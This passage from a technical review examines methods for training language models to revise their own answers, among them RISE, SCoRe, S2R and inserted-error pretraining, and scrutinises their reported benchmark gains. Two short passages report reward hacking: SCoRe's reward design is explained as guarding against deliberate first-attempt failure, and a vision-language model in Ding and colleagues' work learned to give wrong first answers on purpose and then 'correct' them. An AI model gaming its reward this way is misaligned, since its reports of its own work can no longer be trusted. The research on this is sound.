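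Much of the 17.7-point gain over five turns is available without revision. The same trained model gained 13.7 points from a vote over five independent first attempts, so working in sequence added another 4 points. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this advantage is probably real but modest. Qu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of vote with up to ten attempts. After two rounds of training, the sequential vote scored higher at every number of attempts, reaching 60.3% against 57.2% with ten. After one round, the two scores with ten attempts were almost equal, at 57.8% and 57.6%.

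The results on MATH varied more by model. For Llama-2-7B, the sequential and parallel votes both reached 10.4%. For Mistral-7B, the sequential vote reached 18.4% and the parallel vote 9.5%. Mistral-7B therefore learned to revise its answers even though its first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 7.5% to 6.7%.

### Without a teacher, mostly better solving

The results look very different when the model learns from the best of its own 16 samples. Llama-3-8B's accuracy with a five-turn vote rose by 21.3 points, from 52.5% to 73.8%. But its first-attempt accuracy rose by 20.3 points, from 45.3% to 65.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from better first attempts. The gain from the first attempt to the five-turn vote grew from 7.2 points before training to 8.2 after. A parallel vote reached 80.7%, about 7 points more than the sequential five-turn vote.

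After training, Mistral-7B gained 2.7 points from further turns, down from 5.3 before training. Qu and colleagues report a gain of 6.6 points after training, but the two scores in their table, 36.8% and 39.5%, differ by only 2.7. With a teacher, the same model gained 23.9 points over five turns on the same benchmark.

Even the improvement in solving may not mean the model gained much new ability. The untrained Llama-3-8B already scored 69.7% with a vote over five samples, so it often had the right answer among its attempts, and training on its best samples could have just made it give that answer more often. Its starting accuracy also looks low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for Llama 3 8B on the same benchmark. Qu and colleagues sampled directly from the model's token probabilities, without favouring the likeliest tokens, which tends to make single attempts less accurate.

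The RISE researchers expect that training without a teacher would need many more rounds, and they had enough computing power for only one. A model that learns from its best of 16 samples must first match that standard on a single attempt before it can surpass it. The teacher also supplied correct solutions to problems on which all 16 of the model's own samples would fail, which more sampling might not have done. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) likewise object that RISE relies largely on a teacher and achieves only minor gains without one. Their paper shares an author with RISE.

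RISE's results bear on whether refinement needs weaker supervision than solving. When RISE used only reference answers for supervision, the models learned little about revising. The large gains in revision required worked solutions from a stronger model, and no stronger model exists for problems at the limit of what any model can do.

### The fixed message and the vote

RISE works without feedback in the sense that the message between turns is always the same, so it gives the model no information about whether its answer was right. But the model must produce another solution every turn, so it never has to decide whether to revise, which was the hardest part for the models that Huang and colleagues tested. If the new solution is worse, the vote limits the damage.

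The voted scores don't show how good the latest answer is, but other figures in the paper allow an estimate for the second turn. After one round with a teacher, Llama-2-7B solved 35.6% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt, and 51.9% within two turns if it stopped as soon as it was right. The first revision therefore repaired 16.3 of the remaining 64.4 points, a fix rate of about 25%. For the untrained model the same calculation gives 3%. Qu and colleagues also report that the trained model turned 12.3% of its right answers into wrong ones at its first revision. With these rates, the accuracy of the second answer alone would be

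0.356 × (1 − 0.123) + 0.644 × 0.253 ≈ 47%.

The vote over the two answers scored only 41.4%, because voting gives no good way to choose between two different answers. So the first revision was probably better than the voted score suggests. After more turns, the vote may instead hide a poor final answer, as it would if Ryan's 35 had come last. Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it is hard to use for proofs or long reports.

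RISE's training data contains no examples of what to do after a correct answer, so Qu and colleagues tried two ways of adding them. When they repeated the correct solution as the next turn, the model spoiled fewer right answers at its first revision (6.3% instead of 12.3%), but its five-turn score fell from 50.7% to 46.2%. When they followed the correct solution with a different correct one, the rate of spoiled answers fell to 9.8% and the score rose slightly, to 51.1%. They suspect that the duplicated text taught the model a spurious pattern. Leaving right answers alone may also matter less in RISE than in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, because a right answer still counts in the vote even if the model later abandons it.

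### New problems, other models' mistakes and hard cases

If RISE teaches a general skill of revising, the skill should carry over to problems unlike those in training. The evidence from Llama-2-7B is mixed. After one round of training on MATH, the model scored 19.3% on its first attempt at GSM8K problems and 32.6% over five turns. After training on GSM8K, it gained 7.8 points over five turns on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, but only 0.1 points on MATH. After training on MATH, it gained 1.2 points on SVAMP, no more than the 1.3 points the untrained model gained. Revision transferred in two of the four cases, and some of the benefit there may come from voting.

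RISE also helped Llama-2-7B with the short Python programming problems in the MBPP benchmark. Qu and colleagues found that one round of training raised its five-turn score from 15.0% to 34.0% and its first-attempt score from 19.0% to 27.0%. A vote among answers generated in parallel reached 32.0%.

Training a model on its own mistakes is central to RISE, and this on-policy data worked better than data from the teacher alone. Yet Mistral-7B learned more from Llama-2-7B's mistakes than from its own, scoring 62.7% over five turns rather than 59.2%. Llama-2-7B did worse with Mistral's mistakes, scoring 45.2%, compared with 50.7% when it trained on its own. The researchers suggest that a weak model has trouble understanding a stronger model's errors. If that pattern holds more widely, developers could collect practice data cheaply from small models, but the experiment covers only one pair of models.

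A high fix rate could come from lucky fresh attempts, so Qu and colleagues compared revisions with independent retries. They counted how many problems a model solved within k turns, letting it stop as soon as it was right, and how many it solved in at least one of k independent first attempts. The RISE models solved more problems by revising than by retrying for every k tested, while the untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one did not. This is good evidence that the trained models used their earlier attempts, although knowing when to stop requires the reference answer.

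Over five turns, the model also solved a significant fraction of the problems it had missed in much larger numbers of first-turn samples. Qu and colleagues conclude that revision lets the model draw on its knowledge in a different way. Chance could explain part of this result. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, there is a 60% probability that 25 samples will all fail, and five more independent samples would then solve it almost 10% of the time. Drawing another five first-turn samples for the same problems would show how many of these successes were due to chance.

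### Later training with "try again"

More recent work replaces RISE's separate rounds with continuous reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that training on single attempts leaves models poor at revising. When a model trained this way failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases. They attribute this to the way training concentrates probability on a few answers. For example, if a model gives one answer with probability 90%, two independent samples will agree at least 81% of the time.

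Their remedy was to add "try again" after each wrong answer during training, reward later successes less, and penalise repeated answers. This raised the success rate over several turns by up to 14%, without a teacher. Unlike RISE's message, "try again" appears only after a wrong answer, so it gives the model real feedback. The break rate doesn't affect the result, because the model is never asked to revise a correct answer.

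In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training on the same set of mathematics problems, again with true feedback and up to five attempts. Their own method resembles RISE without a teacher. The untrained model writes all the attempts once, before training, and weighted fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate only the last attempt in each sequence. Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model, solved 40.2% of 500 MATH problems within five attempts before training, 51.2% after single-attempt reinforcement learning, 56.4% with the method of Liu and colleagues, and 58.2% with DRIFT. The single-attempt training raised accuracy mainly on the first attempt, and the model could barely correct itself afterwards.

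So a small model can learn to use the message "incorrect" without a teacher, and the training adds a benefit that practice at solving problems does not. These scores still favour refinement, because the model gets five attempts and is told after each one whether it was wrong. Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the benefit further, because the model can eliminate options, as on CommonSenseQA. DRIFT raised the same model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, from 47.9% to 72.7%. Mu and colleagues observed Llama-3.1-8B guessing by elimination after it was trained with Liu and colleagues' method.

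Practice at revising can also improve first attempts. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained with several attempts per problem slightly outperformed one trained with a single attempt, even when both had only one attempt at test time. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that write code to reproduce a chart. In one training stage, several revisions started from the same first attempt and training targeted only the revisions, yet first attempts improved too. This makes it harder to say which skill a model learns more easily, because training on one can also improve the other.

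## SCoRe: training self-correction by reinforcement learning

RISE taught models to revise well only when a stronger model supplied the corrections. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a single model to learn self-correction from its own attempts. Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), also drops the majority vote that protects RISE from bad revisions. The second answer is final, so the model has to decide whether to change the first.

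Between the two attempts, the model is told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct the error, "if any". The wording is the same whether the solution is right or wrong. In one example, n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. Its first attempt reached 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gave the remainder as 1. In its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

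### Why imitating corrections was not enough

The obvious way to teach self-correction is to fine-tune a model on successful corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions of this on MATH with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, called STaR after an earlier method, the model solved problems and revised its solutions, and the researchers kept only the exchanges that went from a wrong answer to a right one. They repeated this three times. In the second, Pair-SFT, they paired wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problem, much as in GLoRe's global refinement. They also tried adding "right-to-right" examples, in which both solutions were correct.

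The table shows results on 500 test problems, with SCoRe for comparison. The fix and break rates are the paper's counts divided by the number of wrong and right first attempts, respectively.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
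| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

STaR made the model slightly more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, probably because every training example began with a wrong answer. Adding examples in which both the first answer and the revision were right prevented most of these errors, but halved the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers. With the same addition, the Pair-SFT model's revisions never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

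Kumar and colleagues attribute these failures to two problems. The first is distribution shift. The model is trained to fix mistakes the untrained model made, which differ from the mistakes it makes after training. During Pair-SFT, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of the untrained model's attempts and worse at correcting its own. The same pattern appeared with code. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs on a different benchmark, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. The other model, PaLM 2, had written only wrong programs for the repair test, so Gemini did not have to decide which ones to change. This may explain part of the difference, but the trained model also fixed a smaller share of its own errors than the untrained model did, about 10% compared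 with 17%.

The other problem is collapse, in which the model learns to give a good first answer and then leave it unchanged. The fine-tuned models often returned their first solution without editing it. On-policy data removes the distribution shift but does not prevent collapse.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning collapses too

Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, so Kumar and colleagues first tried a plain version of it. They had the model attempt each problem twice and rewarded it when the second answer was correct. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers.

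Two different strategies can earn the same reward. A model that solves 80% of the training problems at the first attempt and then repeats its answers earns as much as one that solves 60%, corrects half of the rest and keeps all its correct answers. Repeating is also easier to learn, because the second attempt already tends to follow the first closely. Once the model always repeats its answer, it makes no successful corrections for training to reward.

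Kumar and colleagues write that only the correcting strategy generalises to new problems. This seems too strong, since reinforcement learning on single attempts raised the accuracy of their model's first answers on unseen problems by 9 points, although that improvement isn't self-correction.

### The two stages

SCoRe's first stage trains the second attempt while holding the first one nearly fixed. It maximises the average of

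r₂ − β₂D₁,

where r₂ is 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 otherwise. D₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for first attempts have moved from those of the untrained model. The constant β₂ sets the size of the penalty (0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code). The model can gain little by improving its first attempts, so it has to write better second attempts in response to much the same flawed first ones.

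The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress between them. It maximises the average of

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) − β₁(D₁ + D₂),

where r₁ and D₂ are the corresponding quantities for the first attempt's correctness and the second attempt's divergence. The researchers set α to 10 and β₁ to 0.01. Fixing a wrong answer therefore earns a bonus of 10, spoiling a right one costs 10, and leaving the result unchanged earns no bonus.

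If both attempts shared a single score, the model would be rewarded for failing the first on purpose. Ignoring the penalties, a wrong answer followed by a right one would score 11 points, while two right answers would score only 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting the first attempt only with r₁, and the second with r₂ and the bonus, which add up to 11r₂ − 10r₁. Because r₁ is already fixed when the model writes the second attempt, subtracting 10r₁ does not affect which second attempt scores best. It does bring the score for an unchanged result close to zero, so training responds mainly to changes in correctness. The bonus also makes a correct second attempt count 11 times as much as a correct first one.

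In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without this separation. The model read images and text, and wrote both answers in one response. The whole response earned 1 point for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and −0.25 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. After about 200 training steps, the model began giving wrong first answers even after reasoning correctly, then "correcting" them. Its overall reasoning also got worse.

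### On mathematics, mostly restraint

Before training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. After SCoRe, revision raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The effect of revising thus improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4.

Most of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Out of 500 problems, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 79 right answers to wrong ones, while the SCoRe model corrected 29 and made 7 wrong. The drop in right answers made wrong accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points, and the additional corrections account for 1.2. The SCoRe model also had fewer wrong first answers to correct, so the share it corrected rose somewhat more than the count did, from about 10% to 14.5%. The share of right first answers made wrong fell from 30% to 2.3%.

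Even the 15.6-point improvement depends on a weak baseline. The instruction to look for an error may have led the untrained model to change correct answers. When Kumar and colleagues used Self-Refine prompting instead, the same model lost only 1.0 point by revising. Against that baseline, SCoRe improved the effect of revision by 5.4 points.

Kumar and colleagues compared SCoRe with training on single attempts only, and tried to give every training method the same number of model samples and updates. Few other studies come this close to testing whether correcting or reasoning is easier to learn. Single-attempt training raised first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%, higher than SCoRe's 60.0%, but revision then lowered it to 59.4%. SCoRe's final accuracy was 64.4%, which is 2.6 points above the single-attempt model's first answers. That difference is 13 problems out of 500, and each score has a standard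 error of about 2 points. SCoRe also wrote two solutions per problem to reach its final accuracy, while the single-attempt model's first answers took only one.

Learning to correct helped, but most of SCoRe's gain came from better first answers. SCoRe's final answers scored 11.8 points higher than the untrained model's first answers, and its first answers were already 7.4 points higher.

The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a rewarded correction can still contain bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find a polynomial whose distinct integer roots multiply to 33 or −33. Its revision reaches the right answer, 14, but one of the cases it considers has roots that multiply to −99.

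### On code, mostly repair

The results on code look quite different. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, rewarding programs that passed all the tests, and evaluated it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. After SCoRe training, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two problems, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

This time the model mainly learned to fix wrong answers. Its fix rate rose from 17% to 32%, while its break rate fell from 9% to 6%. Some fixes were small. For example, a program that counted the even and odd digits of a number failed on negative numbers because it treated the minus sign as a digit, and the revision removed the sign before counting.

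This is SCoRe's best evidence that a model can learn to correct its answers without getting better at solving problems on the first attempt. But first attempts may not have improved for reasons specific to the experiment. The first stage penalised changes to first attempts more heavily for code than for mathematics, and what the model learned about solving MBPP problems may not have carried over to HumanEval. The researchers tested single-attempt training only on MATH, so it is unclear whether it would have raised HumanEval scores as much as SCoRe did.

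### Which parts of SCoRe matter

Kumar and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured accuracy on MATH.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Single-attempt training only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Imitation (STaR) in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

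The clearest difference is between practising two attempts and practising one. The first stage and the bonus each seem to help, but removing them reduced the number of problems solved by only 15 and 9, respectively, so how much each contributes is uncertain. Collapse looks less complete here than in the plain two-turn experiment, since revision still gained more than 2 points when either part was removed.

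Self-correction also compared well with parallel sampling. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote over 16 attempts, each revised once, raised it by 10.5. Using the same number of solutions makes this comparison fairer than many, but both methods used a model whose training had favoured second attempts.

SCoRe trained the model to revise its answer only once. When the model was given ten attempts, its accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. The untrained model's accuracy fell after the first attempt and never fully recovered.

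### Learning to check before correcting

SCoRe never asks the model to state whether its first answer is right, but several later methods train that judgement explicitly. In *S2r*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models to alternate between solving and verifying, and to stop once they judged a solution correct. They first fine-tuned each model, with supervision, on 3,000 to 5,000 examples. Each example contained up to three of the model's own failed attempts, a verification after each, and a final correct solution. The model learned to imitate the verifications and the final solution, but not the failed attempts. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems.

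When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked an answer by solving the problem again, it accepted 91% of its right first answers but caught only 57% of the wrong ones. When it checked without re-solving the problem, it accepted 83% of the right answers and caught 68% of the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues suspect that a model is more easily influenced by its earlier solution when it solves the problem again, so in training they used checks that did not involve re-solving.

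S2R raised a Qwen model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51.0% to 81.6% by fine-tuning it on 3,111 examples, and then to 84.4% with reinforcement learning. But most of the 30-point jump from fine-tuning probably had little to do with correction. Fine-tuning the same model on as many long solutions from a stronger reasoning model brought it to 80.2%, and the developer's own instruction-tuned version scored 83.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, S2R's fine-tuning added only 1.6 points and reinforcement learning another 5.4. More direct evidence about correction is that reinforcement learning made the Qwen model fix wrong answers more often and spoil right ones less often. Kumar and colleagues had avoided imitation even as preparation for reinforcement learning because it led to collapse in their experiments, but in S2R it provided a usable starting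 point.

Methods other than reinforcement learning may also improve on plain imitation. *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used preference learning, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. After each solution, the model writes a marker that either ends the answer or starts a refinement. Training first taught the model to choose the right marker, then to follow a wrong solution with the reference solution.

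Llama-3.2-1B reached 28.1% on GSM8K when it learned the two skills in sequence and 22.6% when it learned them together, barely more than the 22.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. Learning in sequence also made it better at ranking a right answer above a wrong one, which it did 76% of the time, up from 71%. But fine-tuning the model to solve problems, using its own correct solutions as extra data, already gave 26.2%, so the advantage over a good solving baseline was about 2 points.

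ReVISE also replaced each refinement with a fresh attempt, and accuracy was lower. This suggests that the model used its earlier solution when refining. However, the test somewhat favours refinement, because the model picked the most likely token at each step when refining but sampled more randomly when retrying.

### Practice at correcting can improve solving instead

A model trained on corrections may learn something other than how to correct. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned two small models on their own successful corrections. Their method, STaSC, resembles the version of STaR that failed for Kumar and colleagues. The models answered short factual questions, and training adjusted only the probability of the correction, not of the first answer.

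When the untrained Phi-3-mini wrote all the first answers, 29.4% of them were right, and the trained model's corrections raised this to 37.4%. When the trained model also wrote the first answers, 39.2% of them were right, as were 39.4% of its corrections. At its best, the model was about as accurate on first answers as on corrections, so most of what it had learned no longer depended on having a draft to revise. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best corrections were never more accurate than the best first answers.

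These are the best scores from any round of training, measured on 500 test questions in a single run, so they are somewhat optimistic. An answer also counted as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, which could reward a model for naming several candidates. Still, the pattern fits *MM-ReCoder*, where first attempts also improved. Its model did best when trained first on revisions alone and then on both attempts, the same order as in SCoRe.

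*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to comparing reasoning and correction directly, at the level of single steps. In the first stage, the model reads a correct partial solution and learns to prefer a correct next step over a wrong one. In the second stage, it reads a partial solution that ends in a wrong step and learns to prefer flagging and fixing that step over continuing. Both stages draw on the same 10,000 examples.

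For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, accuracy on 5,000 MATH problems was 53.9% before either stage. Learning to choose better steps raised it to 55.3%, while learning only to fix steps lowered it to 53.1%. Doing both in order gave 55.6%. Across seven models, adding the correction stage after the first raised accuracy by an average of about 0.2 points on MATH and 0.4 on GSM8K. Here, at least, learning to correct was not easier than learning to solve, and it helped only after the model had practised solving.

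The same researchers found that flagging more errors was not associated with higher accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, S2R flagged 54.6% of wrong steps and scored 48.7% on MATH, while their own method flagged 33.2% and scored 51.0%.

### Too few corrections to learn from

Reinforcement learning can only reward corrections that the model makes, and newer models may make very few. Ding and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of answers by Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language model that was already right 79.8% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers changed from wrong to right, or about 1.5% of the wrong ones. If such corrections were spread evenly, fewer than 5% of groups of 16 responses would contain one. The share stayed below 1% even when they prompted the model to correct itself during training.

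Their remedy, Octopus, creates the missing examples. The model writes eight responses to a problem, each with a first and a second solution. A program combines every first solution with every second one, which gives 64 pairs, and selects 16 with a balance of successes and failures, favoring pairs that go from wrong to right. At first, training adjusts only the second solution, so it doesn't reward the model for getting the first one wrong on purpose. Later it also adjusts the first solution, but only in pairs where both are right or both are wrong.

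The trained model averaged 71.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses per problem, and each training step took 28% less time. Random pairing gave only 68.6%, so the selection mattered. The 1-point advantage over ordinary training is harder to interpret, because before reinforcement learning Octopus fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples with corrections from a larger model that had seen the reference answers, and the ordinary version had no such help. The model also wrote most of the recombined second solutions after a different first attempt, so they can't address the specific mistake in the attempt they are paired with. They may teach the model to solve the problem again more than to find its error.

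### When the model cannot reason well enough in the language

In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning can produce self-correction when the underlying reasoning is weak. They studied Korean because their models reason much worse in it than in English. When prompted to revise flawed solutions, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean.

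Kim and colleagues trained three models with the group-based reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1, then gave each one Korean problems it had failed, together with its wrong solutions. The models rarely corrected themselves. The researchers then repeated the training after an extra stage meant to connect Korean input to the models' existing English reasoning. In that stage, they fine-tuned about 100 neurons (small internal units) that matter for processing Korean, using solutions that begin in English and gradually switch to Korean.

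| Model | Korean test | Self-correction after reinforcement learning alone | With the extra stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 29% | 68% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly draws out reasoning that a model already has. However, the solutions in the extra stage also demonstrated self-correction, so the models received examples of it as well as help with Korean. Other ways of fine-tuning Llama on the same data led to less self-correction after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the examples alone don't explain the result. Switching off 100 of the Korean-related neurons in Llama's early layers also cut its success at revising Korean solutions from 34.7% to 8.8%, while switching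 off random neurons made almost no difference.

Llama's rate of self-correction on MATH rose from 6% to 71%, but its accuracy gain from reinforcement learning rose only from 0.2 to 2.7 points. Qwen3-8B hardly corrected itself on GSM8K even after the extra stage. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its ability to solve most of those problems without correction. But the test consisted of problems it had failed, so their explanation works only if the model ignored the wrong solution it was given and solved each problem afresh.

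## Training on inserted mistakes and their corrections

SCoRe avoids distribution shift by having the model practise on its own mistakes, but researchers then can't control which mistakes it makes. They can control the mistakes by inserting errors into correct solutions and following each error immediately with its correction. They then know where every error is and what should replace it, and they can choose how often errors occur. Because each correction comes within the solution, the model needs no second attempt.

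Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this approach to test whether models reason better after practising error correction than after the same amount of practice on flawless solutions. They trained small models from scratch, so the models could not have learned to correct errors from earlier training data.

### Word problems with known errors

Their dataset, iGSM, consists of computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another. In one example, every dance studio has 17 school daypacks, every film studio has 13 messenger backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. The question is how many backpacks Central High has. Arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 17 + 13 = 7, and each operation combines only two numbers.

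With such simple arithmetic, the main difficulty is doing the steps in the right order, because the model can compute a quantity only after it has computed everything that quantity depends on. Its typical mistake is to start on a quantity too early. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, could not solve these problems once they needed more than ten operations.

The inserted errors imitate this mistake. After giving the number of school daypacks in a dance studio, one solution continues "Define Film Studio's School Daypack as", although that quantity depends on two others that are still unknown. A special marker then retracts the unfinished sentence, and the solution moves on to a quantity that can already be calculated: "Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as W; so W = 13."

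At the start of each step, the program inserts an error with probability p, and after each error it inserts another with the same probability. The average number of errors per step is therefore

p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p),

which is 0.25 at an error rate of 20% and 1 at a rate of 50%.

The models used the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small (2019). Some were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23. Others were trained on up to 21 and tested on up to 32. A program checked every step, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning did not count.

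### Detecting a mistake

Ye and colleagues first looked for signs that a model trained only on correct solutions detects its mistakes. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. Once the model has named a quantity, the probe predicts whether that quantity can be computed yet. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the classifier and a very small update to the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

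The probe was right 99% of the time across all quantities, but it recognised only about 60% of the model's own mistakes. The drop makes sense because a model normally starts on a quantity when its internal computation has marked it as ready, so its mistakes are concentrated in the cases where that computation is wrong. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that detecting errors is easy holds for errors in general, but much less for the errors the model makes itself.

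Learning to detect mistakes can also take little training data. The first probe was trained on up to half as many tokens as the model itself. A second version changed slightly more weights and was also 99% accurate, but it used only 0.25% as many tokens as the model's original training.

The researchers then had a program delete any sentence a probe flagged, and the model wrote another, with at most ten retries per solution. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from about 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised it to 85%, and to 87% with up to 50 retries. Even with perfect detection, the model drew each new sentence from the same probabilities that had produced the mistake.

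### Learning correction from the start

The next experiment put the inserted errors into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and errors make solutions longer, so the models with higher error rates trained on fewer problems. The table shows their accuracy by error rate and number of operations. The last column averages all 30 tests, including versions with the question placed first.

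| Error rate | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations | 28 operations | 32 operations | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 92.0% | 77.7% | 94.9% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 94.8% | 83.9% | 96.6% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 90.6% | 97.1% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 40% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
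| 50% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 98.9% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

The scores for 28 and 32 operations come from the models trained on longer problems, so they are not directly comparable with the scores for 23.

The inserted errors helped most on problems longer than any in training. With errors at half the steps, accuracy on 23-operation problems reached 93.6%. Resampling with a perfect error detector reached 87%, so the models had learned something more useful than trying again at random.

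Training on so many mistakes did not teach the models to make them, because a correct step can still be the most likely continuation. Suppose two quantities are ready at some step and eight are not. At an error rate of 50%, the training data continues with each ready quantity 25% of the time and with each of the others about 6% of the time, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will still choose a ready one. Excluding the wrong steps from what the model learned to predict raised average accuracy only from 97.5% to 97.7%.

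The models also retracted little, averaging fewer than 0.3 retractions per problem at an error rate of 20%, even on long problems. If about half of those retractions turned a wrong solution into a correct one, they could explain a gain of 14 points on problems with 23 operations. But the inserted errors may also have taught the models which quantities were not ready to be computed, so that they made fewer mistakes in the first place. Testing the models with the retraction marker blocked would help separate these explanations.

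This is one of the few experiments that hold the amount of training fixed, and it found that a mixture of solving and correcting taught reasoning better than solving alone. The corrections seem to matter, not just the exposure to errors. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on a set of solutions, some with uncorrected errors. The model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems held up reasonably well until 25% of the solutions were flawed, then fell steadily.

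Realistic errors are hard to produce for ordinary text, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute. They inserted the beginning of a randomly chosen later step, without checking whether it was premature. At a rate of 10%, average accuracy was 95.5%, slightly better than with true errors at that rate. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%. Some of these steps could already have been computed, so the data probably taught the model to retract correct work.

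### Adding correction to a finished model

If correction were a small extension of reasoning, a model that already reasons well should learn it with light fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues tested this by taking the models pretrained on flawless solutions and fine-tuning them on data with a 20% error rate. They began with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training small additions to some of them.

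The smallest LoRA additions lowered average accuracy from 91.8% to 85.2%, and the best LoRA run reached only 92.9%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy to 96.9%, but this took as many tokens as the original pretraining. Pretraining on inserted errors for the same total number of tokens worked about equally well.

A probe learned to detect errors from 0.25% as many tokens as pretraining used, while LoRA failed to teach correction with 50% to 100% as many. A model that detects a wrong step still has to find a better one. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the model must revise its internal computation to do this, and that this revision requires larger changes to its weights.

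This is good evidence that correction is not easy to add to a model that already reasons, but it has two limits. The LoRA runs changed only the embedding layer and two of the attention matrices in each layer, which hold about a sixth of that layer's weights, so the problem may have been which weights could change. The researchers also didn't test how little data full fine-tuning would need. When correction was part of pretraining, it required no extra tokens.

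*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same recipe to a practical task, translating questions into SQL database queries. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for about 9,000 training queries, and a program inserted later steps too early, as errors. After full training on the flawless steps, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 54.7% of 1,534 test questions correctly. When trained with the inserted errors, it scored between 56.5% and 58.7%, doing best at error rates of 20% and 30%. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the model improved at every error rate, though the largest gain was only 4 points.

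LoRA did badly here too, reaching at most 50.1%, possibly because the model learned SQL less well with LoRA than with full training. Raczkowska and colleagues take the result as confirmation that LoRA cannot teach correction, but they compared it with full training on flawless steps, not with LoRA training on flawless steps.

### When inserted errors fail

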